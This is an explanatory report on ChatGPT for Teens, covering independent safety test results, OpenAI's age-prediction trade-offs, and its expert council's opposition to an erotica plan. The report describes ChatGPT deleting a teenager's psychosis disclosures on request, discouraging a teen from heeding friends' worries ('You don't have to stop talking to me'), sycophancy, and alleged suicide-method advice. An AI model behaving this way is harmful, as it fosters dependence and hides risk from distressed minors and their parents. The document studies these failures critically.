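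The August 2026 version went further on relationships, saying that with users under 18, ChatGPT should avoid talking romantically and should not foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It should not start describing itself as the user's friend or play a character in a sexual or violent scene, even one that isn't graphic. That would rule out a war story in which the chatbot speaks as a soldier under fire, though few people would object to such a story for an adult.

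Adults also object to these rules. OpenAI's policy is to apply the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age, so some adults lose features until they prove how old they are. Altman acknowledged in September 2025 that users' freedom and teenagers' safety "are in conflict" and that not everyone would agree with his company's choice, PC Gamer reported. For most adults, the harm is inconvenience and having to give proof of age to another company. This matters, particularly to people who use ChatGPT to discuss private matters, but it is easier to reverse than the harm to a teenager whom OpenAI treats as an adult.

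### What ChatGPT for Teens added

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT. It adds settings, instructions, classifiers and screens, which OpenAI switches on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or when its software estimates that the user is under 18. Teenagers no longer need to link their account to a parent's to get the content safeguards, but the alerts still require a linked account.

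OpenAI began giving all users "gentle reminders" to take breaks in August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). For teenagers, a reminder should now appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the reminder also emphasizes that ChatGPT is an AI and that nobody has to answer it straight away. A rule based on total use over three hours should in principle also apply to a teenager who keeps starting new chats.

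Several features concern homework. Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of a finished answer, and Study Hours turns it on by default at times a parent or teenager chooses. A new homework reminder is designed to detect when someone wants ChatGPT to do an assignment and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), "redirect them toward Study Mode".

The company also extended its alerts for parents to cover eating disorders. In 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-olds had got ChatGPT to explain how to conceal an eating disorder (Fortune, 2026). Trained reviewers check the new alerts, as they do those for self-harm. OpenAI announced the alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, so in the meantime parents who had read the announcement might have relied on a safeguard that was not yet active.

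Engadget spoke to child-safety experts when ChatGPT for Teens launched. Some were more enthusiastic than others, but all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended it to families, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

### How Common Sense Media tested it

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its test results in *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October 2026. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August, before the launch, then repeated the same prompts on accounts with the new version from 25 August to 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

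The testers used 390 different mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then recorded what each reply offered. Because the standard was set beforehand, no one could adjust it after seeing the replies. The institute did not measure how closely its raters agreed.

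OpenAI released new models in August and September, so a change between the July and late September rounds may have come from the model rather than the teenage settings, as the institute acknowledges. The results after launch are still good evidence about the product teenagers were using that month.

The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five areas. The institute's summary covers alerts to parents, support in a crisis, ChatGPT talking like a friend, study tools, and teenagers who register as adults.

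### Alerts that did not arrive

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as Amara and three other teenagers, one cutting herself, one starving herself and one purging. All the conversations were explicit from the first few messages, and they lasted from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to notify a parent within an hour, but none of the conversations produced an alert.

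Only the accounts that testers used for weeks produced any parent alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which the psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, including 251 that called for a crisis resource. This also led to two alerts, but both came within an hour of testing on those subjects. Four alerts are too few to estimate a typical delay. The institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar message.

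OpenAI replied that most of the testing of new accounts may have finished before the link was fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It had told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts. The delay is also a weakness in itself, because a parent who links accounts in the evening may get no warning about a conversation that night. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft.

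The institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the older accounts also gave the software many more chances to raise an alarm. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a full day and then hold a single explicit conversation on each. If the institute is right, the system might still have sent an alert about Adam Raine, whose flagged messages rose over several months, but it would do much less for a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and mentions suicide for the first time.

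### Fewer hotlines and fewer questions

The table gives the share of replies to the 201 crisis prompts that offered each kind of help, followed by hotline referrals for two kinds of prompt.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
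| Suicide and self-harm: named a hotline | 88% | 77% |
| Depression: named a hotline | 63% | 3% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74 per cent of warranted referrals, missing more than one in four. It had missed almost as many before, and the difference of about six prompts could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and harder to attribute to chance, especially for depression, where they almost disappeared. ChatGPT also advised teenagers to tell an adult more often, which is an improvement, and for many teenagers a nearby adult is more useful than a hotline.

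Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level on the same prompts. Before the launch, nearly all replies to crisis prompts included a question, often about whether the teenager was faint or in pain at that moment. Afterwards, only 13 per cent included one. Such a question is needed to establish whether someone who describes a deep cut is still bleeding.

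The institute's clinicians thought ChatGPT's replies were often sound in substance. It refused to set a minimum calorie count for a supposed 13-year-old with an eating disorder and would not help her hide her habits from her mother. It handled other conversations badly. After a tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was all a joke, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. Late in another conversation about psychosis, the app asked the teenager which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI had partly blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on short-term user feedback, which is especially unreliable when it comes from a teenager in psychosis.

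OpenAI disputes the findings on referrals. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company says its larger-scale data shows more hotline resources appearing for users under 18 during the test period. Real use is a better guide than invented prompts to what teenagers usually see. But the number of hotlines displayed could rise even if the share of crisis conversations receiving one fell, if more teenagers were using ChatGPT or more of them were in distress. OpenAI would need to publish that share to support its objection.

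The institute expects ChatGPT to recognise at least 95 per cent of cases that call for a referral in each of five areas of severe harm, and it gives the worst safety rating for a failure in any of them. ChatGPT offered some resource in 88 per cent of the suicide and self-harm cases, both before and after the launch. The testers found that it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for starving, whereas the Raines say it gave their son methods of suicide. The "Unacceptable" rating therefore means that ChatGPT is unreliable at referring teenagers for help, not that it usually gives dangerous instructions.

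ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, and Torney had called the 2025 controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. Neither fact suggests that Common Sense Media set out to find fault.

### Study tools, breaks and friendly talk

Some of the controls were easy to bypass. During Study Hours the app puts "@study" in front of each message, and a teenager who deletes it once can use ordinary ChatGPT for the rest of that chat. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made this possible after consulting education experts and teenagers. The choice is defensible, since a teenager blocked from one chatbot can open another, and the help page states clearly that Study Hours do not restrict access. The homework reminder is harder to defend. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91 per cent of tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from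 about 80 per cent of them before the launch.

Quiet Hours shut the app, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent almost 400 prompts across several chats. The software seems to have been measuring the length of a chat, although the 90-minute rule is supposed to be based on the time a teenager spends on ChatGPT.

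The institute found firmer limits on sex and romance. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But it went along with subtler requests, answering in character when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It refused to play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, but began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

The new rules had little visible effect on how ChatGPT handled friendship. Testers sent it 168 prompts using accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most of the replies matched those from before the launch, some almost word for word. ChatGPT still chose deep blue when asked for its favourite colour. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

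Claiming a favourite colour breaks the rule against implying feelings but seems harmless. The second reply is more worrying because it weakens a warning from real friends, which is much closer to what allegedly happened when Adam Raine talked about his brother. The institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting". Removing them would make ChatGPT more literally accurate, but a distressed teenager might take the colder reply as a rejection. OpenAI also lets teenagers make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which Torney and Radesky had warned might conflict with its rule against emotional dependence.

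Torney said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way to notice. Parents who expect an alert may check on their child less often, so an unreliable alert can leave some families worse off than having no alert.

The teenage features don't help teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes saying that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI didn't move the accounts to the teenage version during the test. The company told Fried that it relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some weaker content protections in the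 meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date can spend at least a week without the full protections, though it was too short to show whether OpenAI would eventually have moved the accounts.

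## Estimating users' ages

OpenAI can apply its teenage protections only to users it knows or suspects are under 18, and a child can avoid them by typing an earlier year of birth. Before OpenAI introduced age prediction, a watchdog found that ChatGPT asked for a birthday without checking it and kept answering fake accounts that openly mentioned a teenager's age and weight, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Few adults have any reason to claim to be 15, so OpenAI can usually believe users who do, but a claim to be 18 is less reliable because a 15-year-old might make it to get the adult version.

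Companies can get better evidence of a user's age in two ways. Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Age verification requires the user to prove their age with a document, a face scan or another outside check. OpenAI mostly uses prediction to sort accounts and verification to correct cases where an adult was wrongly classified as under 18.

### From the announcement to the European release

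On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it was working on age prediction. It warned in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age", and called parental controls the most reliable option for families in the meantime. It began releasing the system on 20 January 2026, as it prepared to allow adult content in ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). At first, OpenAI applied content restrictions to users it predicted were under 18. Since August 2026, it has moved them into ChatGPT for Teens.

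OpenAI's January 2026 launch of age prediction did not include the European Union. That month, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) promised a release there "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* promised one "soon". The company's help page still said "in the coming weeks" on 19 August, seven months after the launch, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* pointed out. Two weeks later, the European Commission gave OpenAI until the end of November to meet stricter obligations for ChatGPT, including better protection of minors, according to Tageblatt's *EU-Kommission zieht die Schrauben an* (2026). By late November, OpenAI had removed the line from the help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. This suggests the release had reached the EU or was close, but the page gives no date for it.

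### What the system looks at

OpenAI names five signals: the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account over time, how old the account is, and the age they gave. Notebookcheck contrasts a new account that discusses homework and video games in the evening with a three-year-old account that asks about tax at ten in the morning. Neither pattern proves a user's age, since teachers also discuss homework and teenagers are free in the morning during school holidays. The model has to combine many weak signals, and its estimate can change as it receives more.

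OpenAI seems to rely heavily on a stated adult age, at least at first. Accounts that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version all week, although OpenAI's policy is to apply the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age. Taken literally, that policy would put nearly every new account in the teenage version, because a new account has no history.

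When the system moves an adult's account to the teenage version, the account stays open and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify. The user can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie or a photo of a government ID, and in some countries, such as Italy, it may ask for both. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age but not the images, which it deletes within seven days. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting the user's age. The adult then doesn't have to appeal again, but the system won't detect a child who later starts using the account.

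Most adults who don't want to verify can stay in the teenage version, but OpenAI shows some users a separate notice that requires them to verify by a deadline. According to an earlier version of the help page, users in Italy had 60 days from the first prompt before they lost certain features.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Age prediction can mistake a minor for an adult, leaving the minor without protections, or mistake an adult for a minor, removing features the adult should have. The model typically gives each account a score, such as an estimated probability that the user is under 18, and the company chooses the score above which it applies the teenage version. Lowering that threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

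Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million accounts and that minors hold 10 per cent of them. If the system misses 12 per cent of the 10 million minors and wrongly restricts 5 per cent of the 90 million adults, the errors are:

10,000,000 × 0.12 = 1.2 million missed minors

90,000,000 × 0.05 = 4.5 million restricted adults

There are nine times as many adults as minors, so the system wrongly restricts far more adults than the number of minors it misses, even though its error rate is less than half as high for adults. About a third of the accounts in the teenage version (4.5 million of 13.3 million) would belong to adults. The table also includes two other thresholds for the same model, again with invented error rates.

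| Threshold for applying the teenage version | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5%, or 0.5 million | 12%, or 10.8 million |
| Middle | 12%, or 1.2 million | 5%, or 4.5 million |
| High | 25%, or 2.5 million | 1%, or 0.9 million |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one protects another 700,000 minors and restricts another 6.3 million adults, or nine adults for each minor. That could still be justified, because restricted adults can usually appeal, while a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult is unlikely to report the error.

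OpenAI also has a financial reason to avoid restricting adults. According to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, it may show advertisements to adults on its free and Go plans but currently shows none to teenagers, so it loses some revenue whenever it mistakes an adult on those plans for a minor. Nothing suggests that this has influenced the threshold, but it is a good reason to want both error rates published. One rate alone is not very informative, because a company that treated every user as a minor could truthfully report that it misses no minors. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model or better evidence about each user.

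### The reported 12 per cent

When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, OpenAI had not said how accurate its system was in testing, according to The Next Web. The only error rate in circulation comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that many outlets repeated. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the Journal reported that the system was "at one point" misidentifying minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* places the figure "at one stage during testing", and The Decoder gives the same rate. Because these articles all repeat the Journal's report, their agreement does not make the figure more certain.

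OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. It does not seem to have denied the figure, but it gave no number in its reply that anyone could check.

Engadget and The Decoder also reported that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. Twelve per cent of them would be 12 million, but the number who went without the protections was probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections whatever the model predicts. If half gave their real age and the model misclassified 12 per cent of the rest as adults, 6 million would be in the adult version.

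The error rate could be higher than 12 per cent for teenagers who lie about their age. Press reports do not explain how OpenAI knew the true ages of the people in its test. If it used accounts whose owners had said they were minors, it was testing on easier cases, since someone who enters a false birth date may also avoid mentioning school. The reports also give no matching error rate for adults, so we can't tell whether the 12 per cent reflects a weak model or a high threshold for classifying someone as a minor. OpenAI may also have improved the system since the test.

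Meta has blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That count shows how many people such systems can affect, but it doesn't give their error rates, because it leaves out the children Meta missed and doesn't show how many older users it blocked by mistake.

### What outsiders have found

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age checks in AI chatbots, found that the chatbots could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to their companies' policies. The researchers also built a working prototype of an age gate. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests with adult accounts showed the same gap between identifying a child and acting on it, since ChatGPT had acknowledged the testers' claims to be 13.

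In these cases, the model that writes the replies had enough information to recognise the child, but the system that sets the account's age category did not act on it within a week. OpenAI could switch an account to the teenage version as soon as a user plainly states an age under 18. Some adults would trigger this by joking or by pasting in a message from their child, but they could appeal as they do now. The switch would miss teenagers who never mention their age, so OpenAI would still need to predict ages.

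Adults have reported the opposite error. Soon after the January release, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had been tagged as teenagers and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. Their complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. They also give a lopsided picture of the system's errors, because teenagers who escape restrictions don't complain the way adults who lose features do.

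The same imbalance could affect OpenAI's efforts to improve the model. The company says that using the system helps it learn which signals make predictions more accurate, but to learn this it needs some users' true ages. Verification provides these mainly for adults who appealed. OpenAI could get a less biased estimate of both errors by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages, though teenagers who had lied about their age would be the least likely to accept.

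An overall error rate could also hide large differences between groups. An adult finishing school late, or writing simple sentences in a second language, might look like a teenager to a model that relies on topics and patterns of use. Whether this happens with OpenAI's system is unknown, and finding out would require error rates for each group.

### Documents, face scans and device settings

The alternatives to prediction have different weaknesses:

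| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Adults it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from use | Weak for new accounts and for users who disguise their habits | Needs no document, but analyses everyone's behaviour | Those whose habits resemble a teenager's |
| Face scan | Poor at separating a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old | Needs an image of the face | Those who look young or have no camera |
| Identity document | Exact, if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | Discloses a name, a photograph and a birth date | Those without an accepted document |
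| App store or device setting | Depends on who set up the device and what age they entered | Can disclose only an age range | Those using a shared or wrongly configured device |

A face scan estimates age from appearance, and an error of a year or two can put someone near 18 on the wrong side of the line. A company can use a stricter threshold, for example accepting a face scan alone only if the person looks at least 25, but then more young adults have to show a document. Accuracy also tends to vary with sex, skin tone and image quality, so an appeal by selfie may fail more often for some adults than for others.

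Checking identity documents is the most accurate method. Persona compares the photo on the ID with a selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's passport. Users can cover their ID number, but their full name, face and date of birth must be visible. In most countries, OpenAI's appeal process excludes fewer people by accepting either an ID or a selfie, so someone without a camera can use an ID and someone without an ID can try a selfie. An adult who has no ID and whose age the face scan estimates as 16 has no obvious way to prove their age.

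A device setting lets a parent enter a child's age when setting up a phone, and the phone or its app store then sends each app only the user's age range. This signal is available from the first message, when a prediction model has very little data, and it doesn't require analysing conversations. It fails when a child uses a parent's laptop or when the parent entered a false age. Because the signal and prediction have different weaknesses, using both should catch more children than either would alone.

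The best privacy argument for age prediction is that it limits how many people must prove their age. In the invented example with the middle threshold, 4.5 million adults would have to choose between verifying their age and staying in the teenage version. All 90 million adults would face that choice if the company required proof from everyone who wanted the adult version.

### Objections from both sides

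In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said that age checks "must be the least intrusive possible", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*. OpenAI's system may not meet that standard. Most adults never have to show a document, but the company analyses what they talk about and when, and people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a shop that checks their age. A user who objects can verify their age instead, if the option is available for the account, but that also reduces their privacy.

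Identity documents can also leak. IT Brief UK describes storing them with outside vendors as a continuing security risk and points to earlier breaches at other technology companies. One such breach, at a contractor for the chat platform Discord, may have exposed ID images users had submitted for age checks. If Persona keeps to its seven-day deletion policy, that limits how much a thief could take at any one time, but people who have just verified would still be at risk.

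The NYU centre is more worried about smaller companies. Character.AI, which runs a popular companion app, says it might share users' data with advertising partners. The centre argues that if laws require such companies to check ages, they will collect more valuable personal data and may be tempted to sell access to it. Much of this concern would be addressed if a separate company checked ages and passed on only the result, an arrangement OpenAI already uses.

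Child-safety groups worry more about the minors the system misses. Torney and Radesky wrote that outsiders did not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Logged-out use is especially hard to deal with because there is no account history to examine. The Next Web also asked how many teenagers get out of the teenage version after being correctly placed in it. Lowering the threshold would not help with logged-out teenagers or those who get out, and it would send more adults to Persona, which privacy critics want to avoid.

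OpenAI describes a system that estimates only whether a user is over or under 18. If it correctly identified an 11-year-old as a minor, the child would get a version of ChatGPT designed for teenagers, even though ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used, and some of them were probably under 13.

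## The expert council and the plan for adult content

OpenAI wanted age prediction partly so that it could offer erotic conversations with ChatGPT to adults but not to teenagers. Sam Altman announced that plan on 14 October 2025, the same day the company introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside advisers. Three months later the advisers unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI has published very little of their advice, so this dispute, which the press revealed, is the best evidence of how much influence they have.

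### Members and remit

The council started with eight members, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Most of them study how technology affects mental health or child development. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital researches young people's use of social media, for example, and David Mohr of Northwestern University studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. Robert Ross, who began his career as a paediatrician, used to run a Californian health foundation.

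By June 2026, OpenAI's page *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six members. It no longer included Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford professor who studies human behaviour and technology, or Sara Johansen of Stanford. OpenAI gave no reason on the page. People leave advisory bodies for many ordinary reasons, so their absence is not evidence of a protest.

Seven weeks after the Raines sued, Ars Technica criticised the council's line-up in the headline *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. None of the six biographies on OpenAI's page mentions suicide prevention. OpenAI does get advice from suicide prevention specialists in its Global Physician Network, which helped with the October retraining. But these clinicians work mainly on how ChatGPT replies, while the council advises on OpenAI's broader approach to wellbeing, so a specialist on the council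 could have influenced different decisions.

OpenAI asked the council to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The council meets regularly to discuss subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. Before forming the council, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about parental controls, and they helped decide which controls to build first and how to word the alerts to parents. OpenAI also says it worked closely with the council on the trusted contact feature for adults.

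OpenAI makes the final decisions. When it announced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It did not say whether it pays the members, how long they serve, what internal data they can see or whether they may discuss their advice in public. It promised to share what came out of the council's work, which leaves OpenAI to choose what the public hears. At least one member, Ross, already had a connection with the company, having advised a commission on its nonprofit arm.

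### Altman's announcement

OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content in 2021. In May 2024 it published a document saying it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts", Michigan Public (2024) reported. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said OpenAI was not trying to create AI porn at that point and ruled out deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people.

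In his October 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had none, according to 404 Media. He promised that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. The post surprised OpenAI's staff and frustrated some of them, partly because the company had introduced the council only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

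Critics included the entrepreneur Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to how society treats R-rated films. The comparison supports letting adults choose what they see. It is less useful for thinking about attachment, because a film ends after two hours and does not respond to the viewer, whereas a chatbot can continue the same romance every night.

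OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the plan. Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. He announced the plan amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The announcement came in the same month as the "Code Orange" over competition.

### What the council objected to

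OpenAI missed the December date. According to *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told reporters that month that she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026. She said the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages.

In January OpenAI briefed the council on its progress. Most accounts of the meeting rely on the Wall Street Journal's report. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote against the plan, while Engadget says only that the members were unanimous in their warnings, so there may not have been a formal vote. The members warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".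 OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

Some evidence supports the warning about dependence. Conversations that included romantic talk were much longer in the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, but the logs came from people who came to harm, so they are weak evidence about an adult who asks for an erotic story once a month. OpenAI planned to allow only text at launch, and a spokesperson told the Journal that the result would be smut rather than pornography. Leaving out images reduces the risk of deepfakes but does little to prevent dependence, since many users had already become attached to GPT-4o through text.

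OpenAI never settled in public whether it would give access to anyone its age prediction software judged to be an adult. Engadget and The Decoder concluded from the software's reported error rate that millions of minors could have gained access, but that follows only if the software's judgment was enough to get in. Altman had promised erotica to *verified* adults, and a document check would have stopped many of the teenagers whom the software misjudged. However, Simo had linked the launch to better age prediction, which suggests that OpenAI meant to rely on it at least in part.

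OpenAI's employees raised further concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of sexual abuse. It had trained its models to avoid explicit material and now had to train them to produce some. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the developers had trouble filtering incest and bestiality out of the data.

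### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by The Currency. The Journal's sources said she had opposed the adult-content plan.

OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

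The timing fits either account, because a company can dismiss a critic of its plans for an unrelated reason. Evidence that could settle the matter, such as the complaint against her and when managers discussed it, is not public. Her case is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI treats dissent, though other employees may have drawn conclusions from it.

### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

In early March OpenAI postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. It also said that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. OpenAI still intended to release the feature at that point.

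On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In early September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

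Press accounts differ on whose opposition led OpenAI to shelve the feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers. Sriram's Reuters summary of the Financial Times story mentions only employees and investors. Some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. A former senior employee said the issue had contributed to their decision to leave, and that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

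The reversal may also have had little to do with wellbeing. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT as it focused on business customers and prepared to go public. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios he saw "a pure business decision" and said it was a bad time to frighten investors with legal or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

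OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after hearing the council's objections, so the council's opposition was not enough by itself to stop it. It is harder to judge whether the plan would have survived without the council. OpenAI promised research on emotional attachment, which was one of the council's two main objections, but employees had raised it too. The council's warning may also have had more effect after it leaked than when OpenAI first heard it, because investors had more reason to worry about the company's reputation once newspapers had printed the phrase "sexy suicide coach".

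### How other advisory bodies work

Other companies and professions have given their advisers quite different powers. Anthropic takes advice from outside organisations, including the International Association for Suicide Prevention. These organisations have their own work and reputations, so they depend less on Anthropic than a council created by the company would, but they cannot block a release either.

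Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about particular posts on its social networks. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, and the board publishes its rulings, which Meta has promised to follow. The board's broader policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta replies to them publicly. Users can therefore see what the board advised and what Meta did about it, which they can't do with OpenAI's council.

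A hospital's clinical ethics committee usually only advises doctors and families on difficult cases, such as whether to continue life support. By contrast, federally funded research on people in the United States generally needs a research ethics board's approval before it starts, and the university or hospital cannot overrule a refusal. A company that changes its own chatbot and watches how customers respond usually needs no such approval.

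OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the council, because OpenAI gave it authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board of directors in September 2024. The committee had reviewed the company's safeguards for 90 days, and OpenAI published the findings, according to NBC DFW.

| Body | Independence | Access to data | Publication of advice | Power to stop a release |
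|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert council | Outside experts chosen by OpenAI; pay undisclosed | Briefings; no announced right to data | OpenAI decides what to share | None |
| Anthropic's outside partners | Separate organisations | What Anthropic shares | No general duty to publish | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Separate body, funded by Meta through a trust | Material on each case, and Meta's answers to questions | Publishes rulings and recommendations | Can reverse decisions on posts, but not block a product |
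| Clinical ethics committee | Often mostly hospital staff | Details of the patient's case | Confidential | Usually none |
| Research ethics board | Includes at least one outsider | The study plan and reports of harm | Rarely public | Can refuse or halt a study |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company directors | Briefings on safety tests | Some findings | Can delay a model |

The council is weak on all four points, though its members are better qualified than company directors to judge whether a chatbot fosters dependence. OpenAI could send the council's written objections to the committee, which could then delay a feature if it agreed. The council could then influence decisions without having a veto. But the committee's power covers model releases, and OpenAI might treat adult mode as a new policy for an existing model, so it would have to extend that power to features.

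### Advice without a veto

There are good reasons not to let such a council stop a product. Its members work part-time and know much less about the product than the staff do. Other people would bear the consequences of the council's mistakes, since users would lose out if it blocked something useful and families would sue OpenAI if it approved something harmful. Psychologists can estimate how many adults might become dependent on an erotic chatbot, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other adults may take with their own lives.

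A veto could also make the advice worse. A company that had to obey its advisers would have a reason to choose agreeable ones and consult them only after the design was finished. Advisers without a veto can hear about unfinished plans and object to them bluntly, as this council did. Even without a veto, the council anticipated risks, which Simo said in November 2025 that Meta's team had failed to do, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks* (2025).

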